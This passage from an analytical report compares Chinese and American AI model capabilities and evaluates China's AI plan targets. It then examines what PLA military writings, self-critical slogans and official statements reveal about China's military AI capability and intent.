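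Cyberattack is another weak area. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

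China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describes the gap as around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows what scale was used. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader 368, a difference of about 8 per cent that developed over three months.

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI measured an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cyber tests, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output.

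A fair estimate for December 2026 is a gap between the two countries' models of two to four months on familiar public tests and six to ten months on unseen ones. This covers only released models, and labs in either country may have better ones in private.

| Target | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: in step with the advanced world level | Language models one and a half to two years behind | Missed in that field; no agreed overall test |
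| 2025: core industry above 400 billion yuan | 480 billion to 1.2 trillion, depending on the count | Met |
| 2025: some technologies and applications world-leading | Open-weight models, probably robotaxis | Met, but very easy to meet |
| 2025: wide use in defence | No threshold | Civilian data cannot score it |
| 2030: core industry above 1 trillion yuan | 1.2 trillion with applications, about 540 billion without | Depends on the definition |
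| 2030: world-leading as a whole | Best released models months behind | Not yet due; not yet reached |

### How the Western forecasts did

Schmidt paraphrased the plan as a timetable that put China ahead of the United States by 2025. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also suggested, in its 2021 final report, that China was poised to overtake the United States in developing new AI (cited in Ding, *China's AI Implementation Gap*). The commission pointed to China's share of highly cited papers and to investment in start-ups.

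China has not overtaken the United States in the most capable models, but Chinese labs closed much of the gap in language models between 2021 and 2024. Start-up investment was a poor guide to this progress. Sheehan reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024.

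The sceptics correctly predicted that the United States would still be ahead, but many of them expected China to be further behind than it is. In 2020 the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne compared China with Japan, whose challenge to American computing faded after the 1980s, but China's challenge has continued.

Ding's lag of one and a half to two years was a sound measurement of models from 2020 to 2022, but it doesn't describe a lasting condition. His explanations for the lag have held up less well. He thought commercial targets held Chinese labs back, and he had found no Chinese paper on training large language models with human feedback, though he allowed that he might have missed one. He expected censorship to steer companies towards business software, and said they lacked access to open-source techniques for spreading AI faster. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 130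 days behind by Raschka's method, and Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models in the world.

Ding's other argument, that Americans overestimate China's ability to put AI to use, has held up better. It matters because he thinks a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it. According to CAICT data quoted in the DigiChina forum, China's cloud utilization was about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. However, Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) reports that more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers use AI. Sheehan, unlike Ding, thinks China spread new technology remarkably well over the past two decades. The gap between Chinese and American models has nearly closed, but this doesn't settle the dispute over how well China puts technology to use.

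### Whether the plan caused the results

Sheehan, who was in China when the plan came out, thinks it had a real effect. He saw a surge of start-ups and a major expansion of academic research. But he says that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes use such plans to claim credit for what was happening anyway.

The timing supports his caution. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, according to *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). Part of that boom, like Tianjin's AI fund, came before the plan, and the breakthroughs in language models came after private investment had collapsed.

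The government also held companies back at times. Sheehan recalls that the internet regulator basically blocked the wide release of language models for the first eight months of 2023. Competition also explains a good deal of the results without any plan. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

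The plan probably had the most effect on things officials could buy or order, such as university programmes, research grants and surveillance cameras, but their link to the best models is uncertain. Ben Murphy of CSET told the DigiChina forum that China's state-funded researchers remain poorly connected to its companies, and that the government tacitly admits in the new Five-Year Plan that the problem is getting worse. The plan may have trained many of the engineers whom private labs later hired. Checking this would require their career histories, not just figures for total output.

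### The same mistake with "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council set new targets under its "AI Plus" initiative. In CSET's translation, the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and home appliances with AI, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

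Singer's headline recast the target as a wish to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the *economy*, but a country could have AI on 90 per cent of its phones and still run most of its factories without it. The State Council doesn't say whether the percentage refers to people, companies or devices in use. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the target covered the six priority fields or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most said the text was unclear. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the numbers as signals and suggests output per worker as a better test of success.

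Singer doubts that China can meet the plan's targets. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and local governments are in debt. Mobile payments already worked when China spread them in the 2010s, but a hospital needs months or years to fit AI into its procedures. Sheehan leans the same way, noting that government revenue had fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, which leaves less money for the subsidies that made earlier campaigns work.

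There are decent reasons to take the targets seriously anyway. Many of the officials who can act on them work in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which are richer than most places. Sheehan adds that the document gives officials political cover to experiment, and some of its measures, such as opening public data, cost little. Funding has also become easier to get since Singer wrote. Paul Triolo told the DigiChina forum in March 2026 that major banks were increasing lending to technology companies, some by around 30 per cent, and that AI companies were raising money on the stock market. The old output target also looked ambitious in 2017, and the industry beat it easily.

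That precedent should make readers more careful about the announcement expected in early 2028. The ministry will probably report that penetration has passed 70 per cent, and the definition is so loose that this could be true just because ordinary customers had replaced their old phones. Anyone who wants to score the target should write down now what they would measure and what they would accept as 70 per cent.

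### Why civilian success is not military capability

Both the PLA and Taiwan's armed forces can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so having the model is no advantage in itself. The PLA would still have to field it and train officers to use it, which could easily take years. A lag of three or even eight months behind American models is therefore a minor part of the problem.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what an armed force needs. They mostly cover mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, not finding a ship under cloud or steering a drone through jamming. The cyber tests come closest, but the network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

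Civilian results can also understate military capability. The PLA could have an excellent program for tracking submarines that no public benchmark would measure, built by an institute that sells nothing and so adds little to the 1.2 trillion yuan. Judging whether the 2025 target for defence was met would require evidence from contracts, equipment and exercises, which the ministry's industry statistics do not record.

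## What military writings can show about current capability

Contracts and exercise records are hard to get, but officers' articles on intelligentized warfare are plentiful. In 2023 the *PLA Daily* alone printed two or three a week. Analysts who have read many of these articles can say with some confidence what Chinese officers and engineers hope AI will do and what worries them about it, but it is much harder to tell from the articles what the PLA can do today.

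### The main surveys

Of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* printed in 2023, Takagi found that 132 referred to intelligentization or military uses of AI. The most common use, in 40 articles, was decision-making, where AI would draft plans or predict whether they would succeed. Unmanned weapons were the subject of 27 articles, and 14 covered "cognitive domain operations", which try to change what an enemy's people and commanders think. Ten discussed sorting the large amounts of data from satellites, drones and radars. If he counted no article twice, these four uses account for 91 of the 132.

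Takagi examined whether the PLA overestimates AI. He found that PLA writers were well aware of the risks, such as drones that escape control and programs that learn from false data. Many still expected AI to bring a new form of war in which today's problems would no longer matter. One compared these problems to the horse manure that filled London's streets in the early twentieth century until cars replaced horses.

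For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched a Chinese database for academic and technical journal papers from 2020 to 2022 whose title or abstract paired AI or machine learning with a term such as "weapon" or "deterrence". He read 130 relevant papers in full and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies with no clear military links and one from researchers attached to ministries.

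Bresnick picked the 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common pessimism is among Chinese experts. His search terms also favoured weapons. He would have missed a paper on supply planning unless its title or abstract mentioned a weapon, deterrence or strategic stability.

Dahm's 2020 study names nine articles, most of them from official Chinese media between June 2019 and March 2020, but gives no counts. Dahm looked for ideas that set the writers apart from American ones, and concluded that they wanted AI to serve an older Chinese plan for defeating a strong opponent. Under that plan, the PLA would first cripple the networks that connect the enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons, then destroy the isolated units with long-range precision weapons.

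### The operations that Chinese authors describe

The most concrete ideas in Dahm's study come from "Intelligentized Warfare, Where are the Changes?", a January 2020 *PLA Daily* article by Xu Chunlei and two co-authors. It lists four future ways of fighting.

In "autonomous swarm attrition warfare" (自主集群消耗战), large numbers of cheap drones attack together and wear down the defence. Suppose a ship carries 50 interceptor missiles and 80 drones approach from several sides. Even if every interceptor hits, 30 drones get through, and the defender has spent expensive missiles on cheap targets. Chai Shan, whose article on air war *The Washington Times* mistook for an internal report, had explained in an earlier article why a swarm should be hard to stop. According to Iida's summary, the drones organize themselves and communicate with each other, so the attack can continue after the defender destroys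 some of them.

"Autonomous dormant assault warfare" (自主潜伏突袭战) relies on surprise. Robots travel to an important place in advance, lie in wait and attack when someone activates them. One example would be an underwater drone waiting on the seabed outside a naval base. Some of the 2023 articles in Takagi's survey contain a similar idea, in which groups of unmanned weapons take control of the deep sea and strike upward at ships.

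The third idea, "autonomous cross-domain mobile warfare", uses a fast-moving autonomous force to carry out large-scale, long-range strikes. Xu and his co-authors also listed "autonomous cognitive control warfare" but did not explain it. Dahm explained it using other articles, in which autonomous systems compete to understand the battle and decide faster than the enemy.

All four concern future war, and Chinese authors usually make this clear with words such as 未来 (future) and 将 (will). Dong Jianmin used both words in the title of a 2019 article, which Iida translates as "Future Wars Will Be Fought to Capture the Dominance of Intelligence". In Takagi's summaries of the 2023 articles, AI nearly always "can", "could" or "will" do something.

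A title without such a word proves little, though. Chai called his article on swarms “蜂群”作战到底改变了什么 ("What 'Swarm' Operations Have Changed"), as if the change had already happened. But Iida's summary contains only a definition of a swarm and a general comparison with missiles, with no example of a Chinese swarm that has changed anything.

The context can also show whether a writer is describing a current system or a future one. In the article from which Dahm took his four ways of fighting, Iida found a passage on the "command brain" (指挥大脑), a system in which people and machines decide together. Xu and his co-authors contrasted it with the command systems of informatized war, which collect and process information for a commander. They treated those systems as current and the command brain as what should replace them.

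*How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) quotes one Chinese author who wrote that *Star Wars* would "become a reality".

### "They describe it, so they have it"

The examples in Chinese military articles suggest that the writers were not describing capabilities they had seen. To argue that AI could surpass most commanders, writers in Takagi's survey cited an AI system's scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad, as well as the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. An officer who had watched a Chinese planning program win an exercise would have had a much better example, though secrecy rules might have kept him from using it. An analyst who infers from an article on swarms that the PLA has swarms may therefore be wrongly assuming that the writer had seen them.

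Other authors named something that was still missing. One argued in the 2023 articles that AI would have to learn within minutes or even seconds to keep up with a battle, and that only quantum computers could supply the necessary computing power. The capability he described therefore depended, by his own account, on a machine nobody had.

The engineers Bresnick cites describe what the ideas in the newspaper still lack. Drones in a swarm must constantly share data, which requires a far more complex network than a remote-control link, and the engineers worried that jamming would cut even the simpler links. A dormant underwater drone must receive its activation signal through water, where long-range communication is difficult or impossible. It must then distinguish a warship from a freighter, which some authors considered hard in crowded seas.

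Article counts reflect what interested writers and editors and are not a measure of the PLA's capability. Takagi found four times as many articles on decision-making as on situational awareness. Yet by 2023, recognizing objects in images, which supports situational awareness, was a mature commercial technology, while no armed force had a program that could run a campaign.

Extensive writing about a capability may reflect a shortage of something else. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a short Indian commentary, argues that PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience. It offers little evidence for this, but Bresnick's papers suggest that the shortcut might fail because the AI itself needs training data from combat. Several of their authors worried that China had no recent combat data on which to train intelligent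 weapons.

None of this shows that the PLA lacks swarms, since a secret program could exist beside a hundred speculative essays.

### "They admit weakness, so they are weak"

Admissions of weakness are better evidence than predictions, because they concern the present. Bresnick's papers contain a great many.

| Area | What the Chinese authors report | Whose problem, according to Bresnick |
|---|---|---|
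| Trust in AI | Programs cannot explain their advice, fail in unfamiliar conditions and are easy to fool | Also the US military's |
| Cybersecurity | An enemy could corrupt training data or take over a system | Also the US military's |
| Communications | Links are too slow for video and easy to jam | Also the US military's |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper; exercises are unlike real combat | Especially the PLA's |
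| Sensors | Chinese products are well below the best foreign ones | Especially the PLA's |
| Standards and testing | Developers work without common standards or agreed tests | Especially the PLA's |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Bresnick did not systematically compare the two armed forces. It still matters for judging China's capability, because a problem that every armed force has does not put China behind. A paper from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the Chinese military recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. That admission is more useful than a general remark that neural networks are hard to explain.

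Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead in military AI. This is harder to dismiss than boasting in English would be, because they wrote in Chinese for other specialists and open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The Diplomat (2021) relayed a related argument that successful authoritarian governments project strength and hide weakness by controlling the information that leaves the country. Published admissions of weakness therefore deserve attention.

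The most basic of several reasons for doubt is that the authors may not have had access to information about current systems. About two-thirds of the 59 papers had no author with a stated PLA affiliation. Bresnick adds that even PLA authors may not know of the latest systems, and that anyone who does would be unlikely to write about them. His method may also overstate the weaknesses, because even when an author only recommended that China develop a technology, he took this as a sign that the PLA needed to make progress there. That inference is reasonable when criticism is risky, but engineers everywhere also recommend more research on things that already work.

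Some authors who described weaknesses were also asking for money. The harshest account of Chinese sensors in Bresnick's study came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who went on to ask for a state policy to fund sensor companies. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, reports that in 2016 the deputy political commissar of the navy's South Sea Fleet admitted technological weaknesses in his own service and said the navy needed the government's "determination and investment". Both men may have been right, but they would have had reason to complain even if the weaknesses had been small.

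### A habit of self-criticism

The PLA also routinely complains about its own shortcomings. Blasko, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, collected the slogans the leadership uses for this, and Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard counted their appearances in the *PLA Daily* through 2018.

| Slogan | In use from | Complaint | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Incompatibles (两个不相适应) | 2006 | The PLA is not modern or capable enough for local wars and its other missions | 120 |
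| Two Inabilities (两个能力不够) | 2013, revived | The PLA cannot fight a modern war well enough, and its officers cannot command one well enough | 169 |
| Two Big Gaps (两个差距很大) | 2013 | The PLA is far behind both China's security needs and advanced militaries | 78 |
| Three Whethers (三个能不能) | 2014 | Doubts about loyalty to the Party, the ability to win and commanders' competence | 27 |
| Five Incapables (五个不会) | 2015 | "Some" officers cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, decide, deploy troops or handle surprises | 163 |

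The counts add up to 557, but the number of separate articles is probably lower because the "Two Big Gaps" often appear beside the "Two Inabilities".

*PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko 2019), testimony to a congressional commission, describes this self-criticism as the PLA talking to itself. Units probably study the articles in compulsory political training, and the slogans do not appear in the defence white papers, which the government writes for foreigners. The PLA also designed 17 large exercises in 2016 specifically to deal with the "Five Incapables", and in 2018 it cited the "Two Inabilities" as a reason for more realistic training. It is unlikely to have reorganized its training around problems it made up to mislead foreigners.

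The routine also produces false admissions. Once officers understood that their superiors wanted them to find problems, some units reported the same problems year after year to look diligent. PLA writers call this a "problem show" (问题秀) and have warned against it since 2015.

In *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army, Thomas (2020) takes the opposite view from Blasko. He argues that the PLA is playing down its strength in AI and quantum technology, following the old stratagem "appear weak when strong". His example is the 2019 defence white paper, which he reads as saying that China was only then completing mechanization, a claim he calls a "total fabrication".

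Thomas is right that deception has a respected place in Chinese military thought, but his example is weak. A very large army can have both old vehicles in some brigades and excellent AI laboratories, and the official goal for 2027 still includes mechanization. His rule is also hard to test, because if modest statements and boasts are both read as signs of strength, no Chinese text could count as evidence of weakness.

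Blasko and Gunnell (2025), in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, say that Chinese leaders will not show foreigners in public any doubts about the PLA's ability to "fight and win". Blasko's own testimony includes a near exception from January 2011, when Defence Minister Liang Guanglie, standing beside his American counterpart, told reporters that the PLA was at least two to three decades behind advanced militaries. So Chinese leaders can be candid in front of foreigners, although Liang may have found it useful to make the PLA seem harmless.

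The slogans are also limited as evidence here because none of them mentions AI. They are about officers and the force as a whole. They are indirectly relevant because an officer who cannot use his present equipment will probably struggle with something more complicated. Blasko quotes the commander of a battalion that had the newest Type 99A tanks and lost an exercise in 2018. The commander explained that his men had studied only what older tanks could do. This is about as good as a published admission gets, since it concerns a particular unit and a defeat that had already happened.

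PLA authors have continued to criticize the force. In 2024 General Zhang Youxia, whom The Washington Times (2025) called China's most powerful officer, published an essay on the PLA's shortcomings, which the newspaper said included problems in leadership and joint operations. Zhang had warned in 2009 that the gap with foreign militaries was growing because the PLA had not fought for so long. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes a later *PLA Daily* essay that found "profound deficiencies" in joint operations.

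The PLA's public self-criticism may even understate its weaknesses. The Department of War reports that, at a meeting in March 2024, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission complained of false reports to its leaders. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) lists faked training certificates and proficiency reports among the likely effects of corruption. Officers who rely on such reports could overstate the force's capability without meaning to.

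Jones and colleagues took the title of their November 2026 study from "peace disease" (和平病), a term PLA writers have used since the late 1980s for the bad habits of an army that does not expect to fight. The study also draws on interviews with people from six countries or territories, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who have dealt with Chinese forces directly. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble finding and striking targets it had not planned for. That fits the complaints in Bresnick's papers about combining data from different sensors. The study is much more recent than those papers, which are now four to six years old. An engineer's complaint from 2021 is not evidence of what his laboratory can do in December 2026.

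### "They borrow American concepts, so the text tells us about American documents"

Chinese authors read a lot of American military writing and do not hide it. In 2002 the PLA strategist Li Bingyan complained that China's tradition of trickery and neglect of technology had held the country back. According to Thomas, Li urged the PLA to "boldly collect cultural genes from Western military science".

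Chinese military writers often borrow the OODA loop, an American model of combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that goes through the cycle faster can act before the other has understood the last move. Chinese authors in Dahm's study add that deciding is the slowest step, so they want AI to help with it. An article that contains only this American theory and a hope about AI is not evidence of how fast a Chinese headquarters makes decisions.

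The case of "ubiquitous networks" (泛在网络) is less clear. Dahm compares it with Mosaic Warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mosaic Warfare would combine many simple systems quickly and in changing patterns, like tiles, so that losing one does not ruin the whole. The Chinese idea looks similar, but Dahm notes that by 2020 the PLA had been working on linked systems for well over 15 years. Chinese writers may have copied DARPA, or both sides may have drawn similar conclusions from the same technology. Bassler and Noon also could not tell whether China was close to a military revolution or "merely stumbling along" behind American ideas.

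The inference therefore holds for the borrowed parts of a text, but how Chinese authors use those parts can still be informative. Dahm thinks American writers mostly want AI to improve firepower and manoeuvre, while Chinese writers want it to attack and protect information networks. If he is right, a Chinese article that borrows an American concept may still reveal a Chinese preference, provided the reader knows the original well enough to see what has changed.

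When Chinese and American writers cite each other, a threat can also look better documented than it is, even though the citations add no information about equipment. Chinese authors cite the Pentagon's AI strategy and statements by American commissions as proof that the United States wants to dominate military AI. American analysts then cite those Chinese articles as proof of Chinese ambition.

### The precedent of informatization

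The best argument for reading these texts as early evidence is the precedent of a similar debate about informatization. After the 2002 defence white paper, Chinese military writers argued vigorously about what informatization meant for war. According to Dahm, their debate became the basis of the PLA's theory and doctrine of informatized war, which centres on control of information.

Someone who took that debate seriously at the time would have correctly predicted the direction of later developments. In its 2025 report, the Department of War describes PLA-affiliated texts that call for cyberattacks early in a conflict to seize control of information. It also reports that Chinese hackers have already penetrated American infrastructure.

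The debate was a poor guide to when the PLA would acquire the capabilities under discussion. In 2006, four years after the 2002 white paper, the "Two Incompatibles" stated that the PLA was not yet modern enough to win local wars under informatized conditions. Informatized local wars became the basis of official strategy only in the 2015 white paper, and the joint doctrine that replaced the 1999 generation did not appear until November 2020. In 2018 an artillery brigade commander still said that officers used traditional methods and had not changed their training for digital equipment. His brigade evidently received the equipment before it had learned to use it, so even the hardware's delivery date would have been a misleading indicator of when the brigade gained the capability.

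The starting point is debatable. Thomas found 21 articles on "high-tech local war", the forerunner of informatized war, in the journal *China Military Science* between 1999 and 2003. Bassler and Noon trace the PLA's interest to the 1991 Gulf War. By that count, the doctrine took nearly 30 years.

If intelligentization takes the same 18 years, its doctrine would arrive in about 2035, counting from Xi's instruction of October 2017, or 2037, counting from the 2019 white paper. The PLA has so far produced little that would contradict this estimate. The Department of War found that during 2024 the PLA was still developing its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare.

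The PLA may move faster this time because it already has a joint doctrine to build on and can adapt commercial software that did not exist in 2002. But the Department notes that the PLA issues doctrine in whole generations and finds it hard to make small updates between them. The PLA is also still finishing informatization, on which most of the AI ideas depend. One precedent is not enough to fix a date, so 2035 is best taken as a warning against assuming that a lively debate in 2019 or 2023 meant a capable force soon afterwards.

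Analysts also remember informatization because it succeeded. Takagi gives a less encouraging example. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet and others argued that bombers alone could win a war by terrorizing civilians. Air forces did build large bomber fleets, so the writings were a fair guide to future equipment. But in the Second World War, Takagi writes, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. The PLA could likewise build what its writers describe and find that it does not work as they promised.

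### How the Pentagon uses PLA texts

Most American officials probably encounter these writings in the Department of War's annual report to Congress, published in December 2025. The report, which is the 25th edition according to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), draws on them heavily in its chapter on strategy. It refers to "PLA writings", "authoritative PLA texts" and, more than once, just "one text" or "another text". It gives no titles or authors for these, so readers cannot apply any of the tests of authority described earlier.

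The Department needs published military writings most where the official document is secret. It believes that the Central Military Commission "probably" began revising its strategic guidelines in late 2022, and it uses these writings to work out what the revision contains. A few paragraphs later, it drops the "probably" and says that the "revised military strategy" "reveals a growing confidence and comfort with military escalation". The Department may have classified evidence for this, but a reader of the public report cannot tell whether the Commission itself has this confidence or only some articles express it.

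The Department handles multi-domain precision warfare better. It describes what the concept "would" do "as envisioned", which distinguishes it from the force that is supposed to carry it out.

The Pentagon's 2023 report listed all five of the PLA's self-critical slogans and judged that the shortcomings were likely to guide and speed up modernization, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. On this reading, the "Five Incapables" indicate where the PLA will focus its effort. As that effort continues, a complaint from 2015 becomes weaker evidence about officers today.

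The 2025 report relies less on essays to assess current AI capability. The Department looked at what Chinese companies were advertising, including at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. It found that the AI features shown there were either promises about the future or modest functions for narrow tasks.

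## What the texts can show about intent

Official texts are better evidence of what Chinese leaders want than of what the PLA can do, because leaders have to state what they want before a force its size can act on it. But "intent" covers several things, and a reader needs a different kind of text for each.

### Direction, programmes and plans for war

A **general direction** is a leadership's wish for the armed forces to develop in a certain way. Speeches and Party documents are enough to establish one if several from different years agree. A **decision to fund or build** commits people and money. The evidence for it is a text that assigns a task, such as a budget line, a procurement notice or a call for proposals with requirements that a contractor could fail to meet. A **plan to use force in a certain way** covers questions such as what the PLA would strike first and what a machine may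 do without human approval. It is set out in strategic guidelines, doctrine and war plans, which the PLA keeps secret.

If Xi Jinping tells the PLA to speed up work on unmanned forces, he is setting a direction. If the navy asks shipyards for twenty underwater drones that can stay submerged for a month, it has decided to build them. Only a campaign plan would show that the drones are meant to wait outside a particular port, and the navy could buy all twenty without having written such a plan.

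In the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), the most recent defence white paper, the government promises not to attack unless attacked but declines to rule out force against Taiwan. These statements are declarations to foreign governments about the conditions for war, although they look like plans for the use of force. They don't describe the means, so they don't help in judging whether the PLA would let software choose a target.

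### What the leadership has said since 2017

Six official statements, all available in official English, show how the leadership's language on military AI has developed since 2017. The USC US-China Institute hosts the English text of Xi's report to the 2017 Party Congress, and the Fujian provincial government (2021) posted the English text of the 14th Five-Year Plan. Xi's report to the next Congress was *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2022). The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and the government released the plan itself in March 2026. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) covers Xi's remarks to the Politburo on 30 July 2026.

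| Date | Statement | Official English wording | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress | "speed up development of intelligent military" | An instruction to the whole force |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" | A reason: war is changing while the PLA "still lags far behind" |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | "smart weaponry and equipment" | Equipment, and a place in the state's main plan |
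| October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress | "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | Unmanned forces, named together with AI |
| October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | "develop an intelligent military system" | Better use of data, and ways to counter unmanned forces |
| July 2026 | Xi to the Politburo | "gradually establish an intelligent military system" | The word "gradually" |

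The wording has become more concrete over nine years, moving from an "intelligent military" to weapons, combat forces and a system that connects them. But at least one change appears only in the English, because the translators rendered 作战力量 as combat "capabilities" in 2022 and combat "forces" in 2025.

The 2025 recommendations added an instruction for the PLA to step up its use of data. A few years earlier, Chinese engineers had complained in journals that the military kept some records only on paper. The leadership had evidently come to see data as a problem that needed its attention, so the instruction is more informative about intent than another call to speed up.

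None of the six statements gives a number of units, a sum of money or a date for intelligentization. The dates that appear near them (2027, 2035 and mid-century) apply to military modernization in general.

Foreign coverage of Xi's July remarks shows how easily readers can attach the deadline for one goal to another. According to a summary marked as AI-generated in the OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026), the PLA aims to build the system "by 2027". Xi mentioned 2027 in a different sentence, as the deadline for the PLA's centenary goals. The PLA is to build the system "gradually", so it is unlikely to be due within about a year.

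"Gradually" (逐步) is also the only new word in the phrase, since the Central Committee had already called for an intelligent military system nine months earlier. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) omitted the word and reported that Xi called for the system's "establishment". A reader who first saw the phrase there could easily have taken it for a new and urgent order. If the change from the 2025 wording means anything, it makes the goal less urgent, but Chinese speechwriters use 逐步 so freely that the change is weak evidence.

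The occasion is weak evidence too. CSIS calls the topics of Politburo study sessions a weathervane for the leadership's priorities. But the Politburo also held a military session on 31 July 2024, and both sessions fell just before the PLA's anniversary on 1 August. A military topic is unsurprising at that time of year, so the wording deserves more attention than the topic.

### Whether official language predicts programmes

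Analysts disagree about how much to infer from statements like these. Elsa Kania took the AIDP's defence passage seriously, and her reading looked better justified in October 2017, when Xi put military intelligentization into the Party's main policy report. The precedent of informatization, which Dahm described, also supports her reading.

The PLA's own purchasing now provides evidence. In a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul examined thousands of its procurement requests. According to Lim, they found the PLA developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, and concluded that it was further along than most observers assumed. Anyone who had dismissed the 2017 and 2019 statements as slogans would have been unlikely to expect this.

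Morris makes a more modest case for reading these texts. He argues that China's own words matter, especially when readers can compare them with what Chinese forces have done. He expects American officials to assume the worst about Chinese intentions if they lack the texts. But he calls the PLA's doctrinal books "guideposts, not predictors". He recalls that China surprised American intelligence officials in 2021 by testing a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before coming down on its target. He does not claim that better access to Chinese texts would have prevented the surprise.

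The sceptical view begins with the plan's vague language. In DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Ben Murphy called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". He was writing about civilian technology, but the military passages are no more specific. The Party has not published a definition of an "intelligent military system", so an academy that starts a course on machine learning, a depot that buys sorting robots and a brigade that receives new drones can all report that they are helping to build one. The leadership can then announce progress regardless of what the PLA has gained.

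Vague language also lets foreign readers supply their own meaning. In a commentary on the 2019 white paper, NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, recommended "reading between the lines" and took the phrase about the horizon as a hint that Beijing was aware of a new form of war. That inference is reasonable, but it would be more careful if it also drew on earlier editions. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* points out that the 2015 edition already listed "intelligent" weapons among the trends in military technology, so the idea was developing before 2019.

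China's nuclear policy shows the risk of inferring intent from repetition alone. In the 2019 white paper, the government says that it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and stays out of arms races, and it had used similar language for many years. Yet Morris cites the scale and speed of the nuclear build-up since then as one example of American analysts being caught off guard. The government could still claim to have kept its word, because it alone decides what the minimum is.

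The comparison somewhat undervalues the statements on AI. The nuclear sentence is meant to reassure foreigners, who can do little with it. Xi's instructions on intelligentization go to officers and officials whose careers depend on appearing to carry them out, and the procurement requests suggest that many actually acted on them. An instruction to subordinates is therefore better evidence of direction than an assurance to outsiders, even when both are equally vague.

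Frequent mention can also show that a subject has become more important, but not what anyone will build. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, against six in the previous one. On the civilian side, Paul Triolo pointed to the financing behind the policy language, which he called "financial plumbing", including 3.63 trillion yuan in outstanding loans to small and medium technology firms at the end of 2025. Neither the Party nor the government has published comparable figures for military AI.

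The military passages don't rank their goals either. Besides unmanned forces, the Central Committee asked in 2025 for stronger strategic deterrence, faster work on logistics, better-trained personnel and upgrades to traditional forces. A reader can be confident that the leadership wants more AI in the PLA, but can't tell from the recommendations whether drones or destroyers would be cut first if money ran short.

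Kania, Dahm and Morris have good grounds for treating consistent, high-level language as evidence of direction, but the sceptics are right that such language doesn't identify a programme. That requires a text that includes a buyer, a specification or a sum of money.

### What PLA authors say about human control

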